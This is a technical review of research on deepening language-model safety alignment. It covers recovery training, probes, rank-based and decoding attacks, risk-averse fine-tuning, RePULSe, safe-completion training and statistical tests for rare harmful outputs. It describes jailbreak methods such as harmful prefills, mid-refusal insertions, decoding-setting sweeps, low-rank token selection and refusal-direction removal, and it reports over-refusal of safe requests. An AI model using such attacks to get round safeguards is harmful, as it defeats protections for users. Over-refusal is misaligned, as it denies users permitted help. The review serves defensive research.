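Recovery training generalizes to harmful openings longer than those used in training, but its effect weakens as the openings get longer. A model trained on openings of up to 100 tokens still refused about half the time after 500 tokens, when the ordinary model almost never did. *Any-Depth Alignment* describes recovery training as an arms race that only pushes the point of failure deeper, which is a little harsh given this result.

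Searching for refusal phrases can also miscount, since a model that drifted into harmless text or refused after 60 tokens would count as a failure. A 500-token prefill may already contain much of the harmful answer, so a refusal after it shows that the model can still turn back but may not prevent much harm.

The researchers then found a way to restore refusals without retraining. A few special tokens mark the start of each turn by a chat model, and safety training has taught the model to refuse right after them. Inserting the same tokens in the middle of a harmful response often makes the model switch to refusing. With periodic insertions, Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose above 95% even after a 500-token prefill. The original Gemma-2-9B refused 79% to 94% of the time.

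Some models, including a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, did not refuse even then. But a linear probe on the activations at one of the inserted tokens identified nearly all of the harmful responses, at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, so the network represents the text as harmful even while continuing it. Kwon found much the same with a probe on the request, but this probe reads the activations after the harmful text and can take that text into account.

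The harmful examples used to train the probe and the prefills used to test it came from a jailbroken GPT model, so the probe may partly be detecting that model's writing style. But it also worked on text that the tested models wrote themselves. Under four kinds of adversarial prompt, it reduced the attack success rate on Gemma-2-9B from over 50% to 2%.

One of these techniques changes the text the model continues from, and the other is a filter that uses the model's own activations, so neither changes the model's next-token probabilities after the original harmful text. Both help a company that controls the server, but anyone running an open-weight model can leave them out.

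In the same experiments, the recovery-trained Gemma model's refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10% after only 50 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. This is compatible with Qi and colleagues' finding of slightly better durability, because a model may keep refusing plain requests after fine-tuning even though it has lost most of its ability to recover from a prefill.

### Harm that starts after a refusal

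A longer training range would not cover responses that begin well and go wrong later. Lyu and colleagues created examples of these by inserting a short harmful passage into refusals. They tested whether recovery training helps here and proposed a version that trains on such passages directly.

For each refusal, their method tests 32 random positions for a 50-token harmful passage. At each position, it compares the average log probability of the harmful continuation with that of the most likely of four short refusals. It selects the position where the harmful continuation's average exceeds the refusal's by the most, and trains the model to return to the original refusal from there. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

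| Training | Inserted mid-refusal, 25 | Inserted mid-refusal, 100 | Prefill, 25 | Prefill, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from prefills | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Recovery from worst-case insertions | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Training on prefills also helps when harmful text is inserted in the middle of a refusal, preventing about three-quarters of the failures at 25 tokens. Training on insertions instead also prevents most of the remaining failures, and it works about as well against prefills on this model. On Gemma 2 9B, insertion training worked less well against prefills. Attacks with a 100-token prefill succeeded 29.2% of the time, compared with 22.6% after prefill training. Both methods used 50-token passages in training, and both became less effective as the passages grew longer.

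Insertion training also lowered the success rate of an optimised suffix from 34.5% to 2.5%. However, Lyu and colleagues compared the trained model only with the original model on that test, so ordinary recovery training might have done the same.

### Probability and rank

These tests all let the model choose its next token in the usual way. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* (2026) instead lets someone else choose from the model's 20 most probable next tokens at each step. They can pick a token that continues the harmful answer even if its probability is very low. This method extracted harmful content from models that had received recovery training.

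A token's rank is its position when tokens are sorted by probability, and it can stay high even when the probability becomes tiny. Suppose that after a harmful opening, a recovery-trained model gives the start of a refusal a probability of 0.999 and the two most likely harmful continuations 0.0006 and 0.0003. Ordinary sampling would continue the harm about once in a thousand attempts, and the model would have another chance to refuse at each later token. But the harmful tokens would still rank second and third. If more training raised the refusal's probability to 0.9999 and divided the other probabilities by ten, harmful continuations would become ten times rarer, but the ranks would stay the same.

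The usual recovery loss does little to change this order. It depends on the probability of the refusal token, and once that probability reaches 0.999, the loss on that token is only 0.001. The remaining gradient is too small to reorder the other tokens much.

The proposed remedy, PRESTO, penalizes the model during training for attending to the harmful tokens in the prefill. A model that largely ignores those tokens should rank its next tokens much as it would at the start of an ordinary refusal, where the next most likely tokens may also lead to refusals. This fits Kwon's finding that blocking attention to a prefill removed most of the prefill's effect on a base model. Across three open-weight models, PRESTO improved the mean StrongREJECT score, which rates how harmful and useful responses are, by up to 4.7 times under this kind of selection. A lower mean does not rule out serious failures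 on particular requests.

Picking low-ranked tokens may not measure what the model knows, because the person picking could be supplying the content. Someone who could pick any token in the vocabulary could write any text, and we would learn nothing about the model's knowledge from it. Even with only 20 tokens to choose from, each choice carries up to 4.3 bits, so a person who chose freely at every step of a 200-token answer could supply about 860 bits, enough to determine much of the content.

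A selector who steps in only to avoid refusals supplies far less information. Ten such choices carry at most 43 bits, and the model has to provide the rest. Someone who knows no chemistry can choose "First" over "Sorry" but can't tell which of two reagents is correct, so if the finished answer is accurate, the chemistry in it probably came from the model.

Researchers could separate the selector's contribution from the model's by recording how often the selector intervenes, and by having the same selector work with a weaker model that lacks the relevant knowledge. Any difference in the quality of the answers would be due to the model. Without such a control, success under token selection is good evidence that harmful continuations remain easy to reach, but it doesn't show how probable they are under any ordinary decoder. Token selection matters mainly for open-weight models, because the selector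 needs to see the ranked tokens and force a choice among them.

### Changing scores and internal representations

Bach and colleagues turned their penalty on base-favored tokens into a training method, which they call targeted completion. A student model learns to imitate a teacher whose token scores are

1.2 × aligned model's score − 0.2 × base model's score

The method exaggerates whatever safety training changed. In harmful contexts, a second loss term penalizes the squared scores of the 100 tokens that the base model favours most relative to the aligned model. The penalty uses 330 harmful requests with answers, and the imitation term uses school mathematics problems.

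The squared penalty is a crude tool. It pulls scores towards zero, so it makes a token with a positive score less likely but a token with a negative score more likely. Even so, attack success rates for prefills fell on all four models:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

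On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Bach and colleagues measured 0.8% for Qi and colleagues' recovery training, so the simpler method did almost as well. Results on newer models are weaker, and the 44.3% on Qwen2.5-7B shows that a method's success on Llama-2 is a poor guide to its performance on other models.

Other methods work on the model's activations. Refusal often depends heavily on a single direction in activation space, and removing it can stop a model from refusing. DeepRefusal, a 2025 method, removes this direction at random layers and token positions during fine-tuning and trains the model to refuse without it. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* repeatedly suppresses the refusal directions the model has learned, so that the model has to develop several independent ones.

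### Deciding before the answer begins

*ShallowDefend* (2026) is based on the premise that a short stretch of text determines the rest of the response. It therefore trains the model to first write what it thinks the user wants, then state explicitly whether it will comply or refuse, and then reply.

Training uses reinforcement learning on conversations constructed to be either harmful or benign. In the simpler version, the reward is 1 if the decision matches the conversation's known type and the reply is not empty, and 0 otherwise, so no judge is needed. A second version uses a judge and adds the option of redirecting the user to something safe.

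The researchers tested the method on attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. With the simpler reward, the average share of safe responses rose from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% on Qwen3-8B. Asking the untrained models to follow the same format raised the share to 66.3% on Llama and 71.8% on Qwen, so training accounts for most of the gain on Llama but slightly less than half of it on Qwen. In a separate comparison with the judge-based reward, removing the decision line did more damage than any other change they tried. On attacks written by people, the model trained without that line was less safe than the model with no defence.

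This changes where the aligned and unaligned models diverge, as the earlier KL curve shows, but it does not directly teach the model to turn back. The design moves the single point of attack that shallow alignment creates, although *ShallowDefend* describes it as removing that point. When the researchers overwrote the decision, they could make the reply either safer or less safe. A user who can prefill the response could therefore write the decision too, although training also made replies somewhat safer after a decision to comply. A company that runs the model on its own servers can prevent users from writing the decision by keeping control of the format.

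Reasoning models raise a similar issue because they write out their reasoning before they answer. Whether they refuse may be settled during that reasoning rather than in the first few tokens of the answer, and a prefill that goes straight into the answer skips the reasoning. The ability to reason does not seem to protect models much against prefills. Short prefills defeated gpt-oss, and Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses to 96.1% of prefilled requests before targeted completion.

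Bach and colleagues checked Qwen3-8B's responses to 384 of these requests and found that the number explicitly discussing safety rose from 145 to 231 after training. They interpret this as a shift towards using deliberation to prevent harm, but their counts only partly support that interpretation.

| Responses | Safe before training | Safe after training |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning about safety | 9 of 145 (6%) | 196 of 231 (85%) |
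| Without it | 6 of 239 (3%) | 125 of 153 (82%) |

Responses without any reasoning about safety improved just as much, so that reasoning is probably not the main cause of the improvement. A better test would insert harmful text at different points in the reasoning and in the answer, and measure recovery from each.

### The cost in ordinary use

A model could recover from every harmful opening by refusing everything, so interpreting these results also requires knowing how the models handle harmless requests. XSTest and XSB test this with safe requests that look dangerous, for example because they contain alarming words.

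| Method and model | General ability | Refusals of safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery training, Llama-2-7B-Chat | AlpacaEval 51.8 to 49.5; five other tests within 1.3 points | higher than before |
| Recovery training, Gemma-2-9B | almost no refusals on seven standard tests | XSTest 14.0% to 12.8% |
| Targeted completion, four models | five tests within 1.2 points | not measured |
| *ShallowDefend*, Llama-3.1-8B | average 66.3 to 66.8 | XSTest 10.0% to 20.4%; XSB 30.0% to 54.4% |
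| *ShallowDefend*, Qwen3-8B | average 65.0 to 64.6 | XSTest 7.2% to 26.4%; XSB 15.6% to 56.8% |

General ability hardly changes under any of these methods, but this is weak evidence that the models stay useful, because many of the tests are multiple-choice questions on harmless subjects, which give a model little reason to refuse. Lyu and colleagues also trained on ordinary instructions to keep the model useful, but their main experiments measure only attack success.

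*Any-Depth Alignment* says that recovery training often raises refusals of benign requests to double-digit rates. The increase appears on Llama-2 but not on Gemma, so it may depend on the model or on details of the training. The paper's own techniques triggered few false refusals on XSTest with Gemma, 6.2% with the inserted tokens and 0.4% with the probe. These figures seem to exclude refusals that the model makes by itself, in which case the total would be higher.

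*ShallowDefend* calls its model's over-refusal "somewhat higher", which understates the problem, since the model now rejects more than half of the safe requests in XSB. The benign conversations in its training data come from a general chat dataset. If few of them sound harmful, the model can earn its reward without learning to tell a harmful request from one that merely sounds harmful.

A model trained to break off after harmful text might also do so in the middle of a legitimate answer, for example while summarizing a criminal trial or explaining to a nurse how a poison works. These benchmarks would largely miss this error. Young makes the related point that stopping midway can be worse than finishing the response and providing context. Developers could measure the error by prefilling the openings of legitimate answers that resemble harmful ones and counting how often the model abandons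 them.

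## Training against expected harm and rare outputs

Recovery training changes the text from which the model has to continue. Developers can also change the requests, the decoding settings, or the way they sample and score responses. One objective covers all of these choices:

J = E_x E_d E_s E_y [harm(x, s + y)]

Here x is a prompt, d a decoding setting, s a prefill (usually empty) and y the response that follows the prefill. Each E is an average over a distribution that the developer chooses, and the harm score runs from 0 to 1. The developer trains the model to lower J while keeping the usual reward for usefulness and the KL penalty. Instead of averaging over all responses, the developer can average over only the worst ones, such as the most harmful 1%.

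Ordinary RLHF samples the model's own responses at one decoding setting, with no prefill, and optimizes their average score. Recovery training adds harmful openings to the prefill distribution and lowers J indirectly, by training the model to imitate written refusals. Generation-aware alignment widens the range of decoding settings. Risk-averse training uses the same distributions as RLHF but concentrates on the worst responses. RePULSe adds responses from a second model that learns to write bad ones. OpenAI's safe-completion training replaces a yes-or-no harm score with a graded one.

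### Models A and B under different choices

Models A and B from the opening example both comply with probability 0.001. After complying, A continues harmfully 90% of the time and B 5% of the time. The table gives J for several choices, scoring each response 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is harmless.

| Choice | Model A | Model B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no prefill | 0.0009 | 0.00005 | 18 |
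| Half at temperature 1, half at temperature 2 | 0.012 | 0.0029 | 4.1 |
| Temperature 1 with top-p 0.95 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Temperature 1, complying prefill on 1% of requests | 0.0099 | 0.00055 | 18 |
| Temperature 1, complying prefill on half of requests | 0.45 | 0.025 | 18 |
| Worst 0.1% of responses, temperature 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 |
| Worst 0.01% of responses, temperature 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Model A is never safer than model B, but the gap between their harm probabilities ranges from 0 to 0.85. The ranking is stable because the two models differ in only one respect. Suppose a third model complies with probability 0.03 and then continues harmfully 5% of the time. Without prefills, its harm probability is 0.0015, which is worse than model A's. If more than about one request in 1,400 comes with a complying prefill, the third model is safer than model A. A company that blocks prefills and one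 that releases its weights could therefore reasonably prefer different models.

The choice of temperature also affects how much a model can learn. Model A writes harmful responses about 26 times as often at temperature 2 as at temperature 1, so training at temperature 2 would give it many more examples of what to avoid.

### Training on many decoding settings

Huang and colleagues, who obtained harmful responses by changing only the decoding settings, also proposed a defence called generation-aware alignment. They sampled responses to harmful requests under many temperature, top-k and top-p values, sorted them into safe and harmful, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the contrast between the two groups. This lowered the success rate of their decoding attack from 95% to 69%. The same training with responses from a single decoding setting lowered it only to 88%, so the variety of settings accounts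 for most of the gain.

The attack reached a 69% success rate by trying 49 settings on each request. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance fell from about 5.9% to 2.4%. This improvement is real but modest compared with the reductions of a thousandfold or more needed in the tail.

Qi and colleagues' later recovery training, which changed the prefills, reduced harmful responses much more under varied decoding settings. The comparison is rough because the two teams judged responses differently. The result still suggests that a model can become more robust to different decoding settings without being trained on every one, perhaps because all settings draw on the same next-token probabilities.

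### Training on the worst share of responses

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean reward of the worst fraction α of responses. Suppose one model gets a reward of 1 on 990 of its 1,000 responses, 0 on nine and −10 on one. Another gets 1 on 970 responses and 0 on 30. The first model has the higher average reward, 0.98 against 0.97, but its CVaR for the worst 1% of responses is −1, while the second model's is 0.

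CVaR adds much less when harm is binary. If a response is harmful with probability p, and p is below α, the average harm in the worst α share of responses is p/α, so minimizing it is the same as minimizing p. If p is above α, the worst share is entirely harmful, and a small reduction in p doesn't change that average. Training with a very small α can therefore begin with no signal that the model is improving.

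*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to RLHF. The method scores a batch of responses and at first updates the model on all of them, then gradually narrows the updates to those with the lowest rewards. It starts with the whole batch so that the model trains on enough good responses early on.

They tested it on GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, which had to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone or toxic comments in a civil one. On the most negative reviews, GPT-2's mean sentiment score was −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse training, though the standard deviations over three runs were 0.37 and 0.51. GPT-J improved less, from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single run. Both models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive text.

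These results concern difficult prompts more than rare responses. A batch mixes responses to many prompts, so its worst responses come mostly from the hardest prompts. If 1% of requests had a harm probability of 0.5 and the rest had 0.0001, about 98% of harmful responses would come from that 1%. A developer could greatly improve the worst part of such a batch without reducing the rare failures on other requests.

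Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead calculate CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts, which fits the question of a single prompt's output distribution better. They also train one model that takes α as an input, so that an operator can choose how cautious it should be after training. They write CVaR as

max over η of: η − (1/α) × E[max(η − reward, 0)]

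The best η is the reward that separates the worst share of responses from the rest. A small network learns to predict it for each prompt and α, so the method can use all the sampled responses instead of sorting them and discarding most.

The table gives results for Pythia-70M, a very small model, on a task that penalizes harmful responses. The scores come from a learned harm model, and a higher score means a safer response.

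| Training | Mean score, worst 20% | Mean score, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Fixed at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Fixed at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model did about as well as models trained for a single α. On this task, training on the worst tenth of responses also gave better results over the worst 80% than training on the worst nine-tenths did, so caution doesn't seem to have hurt performance. On film reviews, caution improved the worst responses but lowered the score over the wider range. The model trained at α = 0.1 scored 0.66 on the worst 20% and 0.79 on the worst 80%, while the one trained at α = 0.9 scored 0.29 and 0.89. Those scores varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.25.

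Even the strictest setting in these experiments covers a tenth of all responses, whereas the harmful responses that Angell and colleagues found were often rarer than one in a thousand. Zhao and colleagues point out that a method that samples from the model and keeps only the worst share discards the rest. At α = 0.0001, a developer would need to sample about 320,000 responses to a prompt to collect 32 in the worst share.

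Using every sample through the formula above doesn't remove the problem, because responses above η give no information about how to improve the bad ones. Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared error of their threshold gradient that grows with 1/α². This bound is pessimistic, since the sampling variance for each prompt grows roughly in proportion to 1/α when the threshold is set correctly. Even so, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.0001 multiplies that variance by about a thousand.

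A developer can train against harm across all responses while giving the worst ones more weight. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) ranks responses by a learned harm score and gives each rank a weight. Equal weights produce the average, and putting all the weight on the worst α produces CVaR. The paper's method, RAD, compares the trained model's score at each rank with a reference model's and requires the total improvement to exceed a set amount. The paper reports that RAD makes responses less harmful than a limit on the average score does, with competitive helpfulness.

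RAD's constraint counts only the positions where the trained model has the lower cost. A large improvement on ordinary responses could therefore satisfy it even if the worst responses became worse. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not by itself guarantee improvement at every position. Putting more weight on the worst positions makes this failure less likely, but then the developer again has to estimate costs from rare samples.

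### Using a second model to find rare responses

RePULSe, the method that Zhao and colleagues developed, tackles the shortage of bad samples by training a second language model to write them. This second model is called the proposal. For each prompt, training goes through these steps:

1. The proposal writes several responses, and a reward model scores them.
2. The algorithm weights these responses so that they approximate samples from a target distribution that favours low rewards.
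3. It updates the proposal to match the target more closely.
4. The main model writes its own responses, which supply the usual reinforcement learning loss.
5. The algorithm updates the main model to reduce that loss and, at the same time, the log probability of the weighted bad responses.

The target gives each response a probability proportional to

P(y) × exp(−k × reward(y))

where P(y) is its current probability under the main model. The exponential factor favours bad responses, and P(y) favours those that the model is still relatively likely to write. Suppose a refusal has a reward of 5 and a harmful answer has a reward of −5 and a probability of 0.0001. With k = 1, the harmful answer has a probability of 0.69 under the target.

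The proposal won't match the target exactly, so each of its responses gets a weight equal to the target probability divided by the proposal's probability, and the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The proposal's training penalizes it heavily for missing any kind of response that the target includes, because otherwise it might keep producing one type of harmful answer.

The full loss for the main model is

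usual loss + c × E_target[log P(y)]

In the example, ordinary reinforcement learning lowers the log-odds of the harmful answer with a gradient of about 0.001, the answer's probability times the reward gap of 10. With c = 0.1, the added term contributes about 0.07. If the harmful answer becomes ten times rarer, the ordinary gradient also falls tenfold, to 0.0001, but the added term's contribution falls only to about 0.018. Chance therefore explains only part of sampling starvation, because the ordinary gradient shrinks in proportion to the response's probability even with unlimited samples.

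Zhao and colleagues first tried a reward-based update on the bad samples too. It raised the probability of the least bad among them, and the model quickly learned to write responses that were poor but not the worst. Their final method lowers the probability of all the bad samples.

In the two-token experiment, the RePULSe method kept lowering the total probability of offensive words after standard reinforcement learning had stalled. The researchers calculated this total exactly by adding the probability that the first token was on their list of offensive words to the probability that only the second was, which they summed over the roughly 50,000 other possible first tokens.

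The experiment is strong evidence about one small distribution, but the resulting model was not useful. With no KL penalty to keep the text natural, it wrote phrases such as "member member", which the toxicity classifier scored well. In a second version with a heavy KL penalty, the responses were more varied, and RePULSe still reached a lower harm probability at a similar return (the reward minus the KL penalty). With such a penalty, reducing harm further once training is near its optimum must lower the return, because the optimum itself still contains some harm.

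The larger experiments used 20,000 training prompts, a mixture of ordinary and adversarial ones.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Maximum response length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Bad response | reward below −5 | reward below −7 |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.2 | 2 |
| Test responses per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs | 10 | 5 |

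Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and REINFORCE, and with two variants. One variant added a penalty for low rewards to REINFORCE. The other kept the RePULSe loss but replaced the proposal with the main model. With perfect sampling, the added term in RePULSe is equivalent to a harsher penalty on low rewards, so an advantage over these variants suggests that the proposal produces responses that the main model would miss.

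For each method, they plotted average return against the share of bad responses under many training settings and joined the best points into a trade-off curve. RePULSe had the better curve on the larger model, and on the smaller model it was better where bad responses were rarest. RePULSe also appeared more resistant to an optimised suffix, but this test covered only ten prompts.

Every method had the same number of training samples. RePULSe uses half of its samples for the proposal, so it produced these curves with half as many updates to the main model.

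The differences are based on few bad responses. In a related analysis, Zhao and colleagues calculated the average return of the worst 0.01% of the smaller model's responses, about five per run. They chose this share so that its rewards would be similar to those of the bad responses. Averaging over ten runs helps, but the experiment can't show what happens with responses that occur once in a million samples.

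The measure of harm is also indirect because it relies on a reward model's scores. A reward model can give nonsense a low score, so the researchers set strict thresholds to avoid counting it, and so missed some undesirable responses. They also used the same reward model for training and testing. If it scored a harmful response too highly, training would not discourage that response and the test would not count it.

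The heavy KL penalties matter because they let training approach its optimum quickly. With lighter penalties, RePULSe could still beat the standard methods after two passes through the data but fell far behind the same methods after four. It might catch up with much more computation, as Zhao and colleagues expect, but they have not shown this. They also note that the proposal may have little to learn from if the model is already fairly safe, as a leading developer's would be. A capable proposal would also be dangerous if it leaked, because it is trained to write harmful text.

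None of these experiments measured what the model writes after a harmful opening. The form of the loss gives some reason to expect a shallow change because, as in supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on each token's score is proportional to 1 − p. For model A, 1 − p is 0.999 for the complying opening and 0.1 for the harmful continuation.

An alternative, the unlikelihood loss, is −log(1 − p) for each token. Its gradient is proportional to p, which reverses the emphasis, giving 0.001 for the opening and 0.9 for the continuation. Zhao and colleagues preferred the log probability because the unlikelihood loss has little effect on outputs that are already rare. A developer who also wants depth might get better results from using both losses on the proposal's responses than from either alone, and could check this with a prefill test.

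### Making failures less severe

All of these methods can make harmful responses rarer. Expected harm also depends on how bad those responses are:

expected harm = P(unsafe response) × average severity of an unsafe response

A model that gives unsafe outputs 1% of the time with an average severity of 0.6 has an expected harm of 0.006. One that gives unsafe outputs 1.2% of the time with an average severity of 0.3 has a lower expected harm, 0.0036, even though it gives them more often.

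*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that OpenAI developed to target both factors and used to train GPT-5. Older refusal training taught a model to comply fully with requests it judged acceptable and refuse the rest. This works badly for dual-use requests, such as technical questions about fireworks, where the same answer could help a legitimate user or a malicious one. In the paper's example, OpenAI's o3 answered a question about an ignition circuit in full detail but refused a differently worded request for the same information.

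Safe-completion training scores the response instead of the request. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, a limited high-level answer, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 for a response that follows the policy, 0 for a serious violation and in between for a minor one. Helpfulness includes safe alternatives and well-explained refusals as well as direct answers. Some invented scores for a dual-use question show the effect:

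| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The general explanation receives the highest reward. A model that slightly misjudges the limit on detail will tend to give a little too much, whereas a refusal-trained model that misjudges the user may answer in full.

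Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5, and also compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. Another model graded the severity of unsafe responses on four levels. In both comparisons, the unsafe responses shifted towards the milder levels.

The clearest figures come from another 620 prompts about biological risks. Of o3's unsafe responses, 42.7% were moderately or highly harmful. For GPT-5, the share was 14.7%, including 3.7% that were highly harmful. On the same prompts, the two versions of the smaller model were about equally safe, but the version with safe-completion training was more helpful.

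The share of unsafe responses that are severe can be misleading, because it falls if a model makes more mild mistakes and just as many severe ones. Something like this may have happened on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, where the smaller model with safe-completion training was unsafe slightly more often than its refusal-trained counterpart. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe. They also plotted severity as a share of all responses, including safe ones, and again found a shift towards milder levels.

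Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy largely agreed. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, the share of responses they rated clearly unsafe was 33% lower with safe-completion training in the controlled comparison and 50% lower for GPT-5 than for o3. The controlled figure is a better estimate of the method's effect because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

Four responses per prompt reveal little about the tail, and the objective also gives the tail little weight. If an ordinary response earns 0.6 and a severe violation earns 0, a violation that occurs once in 10,000 responses lowers the average reward by only 0.00006. A developer could combine the graded safety score with a method that searches for rare responses. Grading would also make CVaR more useful, because the average over the worst share of responses would then depend on how severe the failures are.

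### The objectives compared

The evidence in this table comes from different models, requests and judges, so the figures don't rank the methods.

| Objective | What training samples | Responses with a direct gradient | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | The model's own responses | Whatever it samples, so few harmful ones late in training | Harm probability stalled in the two-token test | The baseline for the others |
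| Recovery training | Harmful openings with written refusals | The refusals | Success of a 5-token prefill fell from 42.1% to 2.8% on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Weaker beyond the trained depth; can increase over-refusal |
| Generation-aware alignment | Responses under many decoding settings | Safe and harmful samples | Success of a decoding attack fell from 95% to 69% on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Sampling and labelling under every setting |
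| Training on the lowest-reward responses (CVaR) | The model's own responses | The worst share | Better scores on hard prompts for GPT-2 and GPT-J | Discards most samples; slightly worse text prediction |
| RAD | The model's own responses, with costs compared to a reference model's | All samples, according to cost and position | Less harmful than a limit on average cost, with competitive helpfulness | Needs enough samples to estimate the whole cost distribution |
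| RePULSe | The model's own responses and a proposal's | Both, including rare bad responses | Better trade-off curves at 135 million and 1 billion parameters | A second model and about twice the computation per update |
| Safe-completion training | The model's own responses | All samples, according to helpfulness and severity | Clearly unsafe responses fell by 33% in a controlled comparison | Detailed policies and two reliable graders |

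## How to test whether the whole distribution has changed

Counting harmful responses among repeated samples works well for common failures, but rare failures require so many samples that researchers have developed other methods.

### What plain sampling can prove

If a model answers a request harmfully with probability p, the chance that n responses are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. Ten thousand harmless responses therefore exclude only rates above 0.0003. Excluding a rate of one in a million takes about three million responses to a single request, or roughly 940 million in total for the 313 requests that Angell and colleagues used.

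Each bound also has a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident in all 313 bounds at once, a tester can use 8.7/n instead of 3/n, but then needs nearly three times as many responses to get the same bound.

Sending 10,000 different requests once each gives the same figure of 0.0003, but it applies only to the average over requests of that kind. If one request in 5,000 produced a harmful output every time, the test would still have a 14% chance of finding no harmful outputs.

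Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose reporting such bounds instead of a single greedy score. Their bound for yes-or-no judgements also works when some of the sampled responses are harmful. With 1,024 responses, the bound is 0.0029 if none is harmful and 0.0046 if one is.

For harm scores between 0 and 1, the probability of exceeding any chosen score is at most the observed share of responses above it plus √(ln(1/α)/(2n)), where n is the number of responses and α is the accepted chance of error. This bound holds for every score at once, but it is much too loose for rare harms. With 10,000 responses and α = 0.05, it adds 0.012 to the observed share, about 40 times the counting bound. A tester interested in rare harms should choose a cutoff in advance and count the responses above it.

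Scholten and colleagues also show that greedy tests can miss unwanted behavior. They sampled answers from a Llama-2 model trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its greedy answers suggested it had forgotten them, but some sampled answers were correct. On harmful requests from JailbreakBench, three small models' sampled responses were more toxic on average than their greedy ones.

### When most flagged responses are safe

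Suppose the true probability of a harmful response is 0.0001 and the judge wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000. Among 10,000 responses, about one is harmful and the judge wrongly flags about ten safe ones, so only about 9% of the flagged responses are harmful. The fraction of all responses that the judge flags therefore overstates the probability of harm about elevenfold.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

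p = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Here, the correction subtracts a false-positive rate of 0.001 from 0.0011, leaving 0.0001, so a 10% error in the false-positive rate could reduce the estimate to zero or double it. Measuring that rate to within about 5% would take roughly 400,000 responses that people had confirmed as safe.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human labels to estimate both error rates, then makes the pass mark stricter to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. This controls the risk of a false pass, but a small set cannot measure a false-positive rate of 0.001 precisely enough to detect a harm probability of 0.0001.

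For rare harms, having people read every flagged response takes less work (in this example, they would read 11 out of 10,000). This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the harmful responses that the judge missed. If the judge catches 80% of harmful responses and none of the 10,000 is confirmed harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harmful responses rises from 0.0003 to about 0.0004.

### Importance sampling with an unsafe model

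Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples by drawing them from a second model, the proposal, which writes harmful responses more often than the model under test, the target. They then correct for the difference. For k responses y₁ … yₖ from the proposal, the estimate is

(1/k) × Σ [P(yᵢ) / Q(yᵢ)] × h(yᵢ)

The estimator averages h × P/Q over responses sampled from the proposal, where P and Q are a response's probabilities under the target and the proposal, and h is 1 if the judge flags the response and 0 otherwise. A flagged response that is 500 times as likely under the proposal as under the target therefore counts as 1/500 of a harmful response. The estimator is unbiased, so its average over many runs approaches the probability that the judge flags a response from the target.

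Models A and B from the opening example both comply with probability 0.001, after which A continues harmfully 90% of the time and B 5% of the time. Suppose the proposal complies half the time and the target model then writes the rest of the response. Every complying response has weight 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. Among 500 samples, about 225 would be harmful for A and about 12 for B, giving estimates close to the true values of 0.0009 and 0.00005. Plain sampling would need about 450,000 responses to estimate A's harm probability as precisely.

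To build the proposal, Angell and colleagues steer the target by weakening the direction in its activations that drives refusal. Stronger steering produces more harmful samples but moves the proposal further from the target, which makes the weights vary more. Two adjustments bring the proposal closer again:

- Mixing combines the steered model's next-token probabilities with the target's at every step.
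- Switching returns control to the target after a set number of tokens. The two models agree from then on, so the later tokens do not affect the weight.

Switching takes advantage of shallow alignment, because a shallowly aligned target will usually continue a harmful answer once the steered model has begun it. A target with good recovery training would abandon the harmful answer more often, so the steered model would have to write more of the response. The method would therefore probably save fewer samples on the models that most need a careful test.

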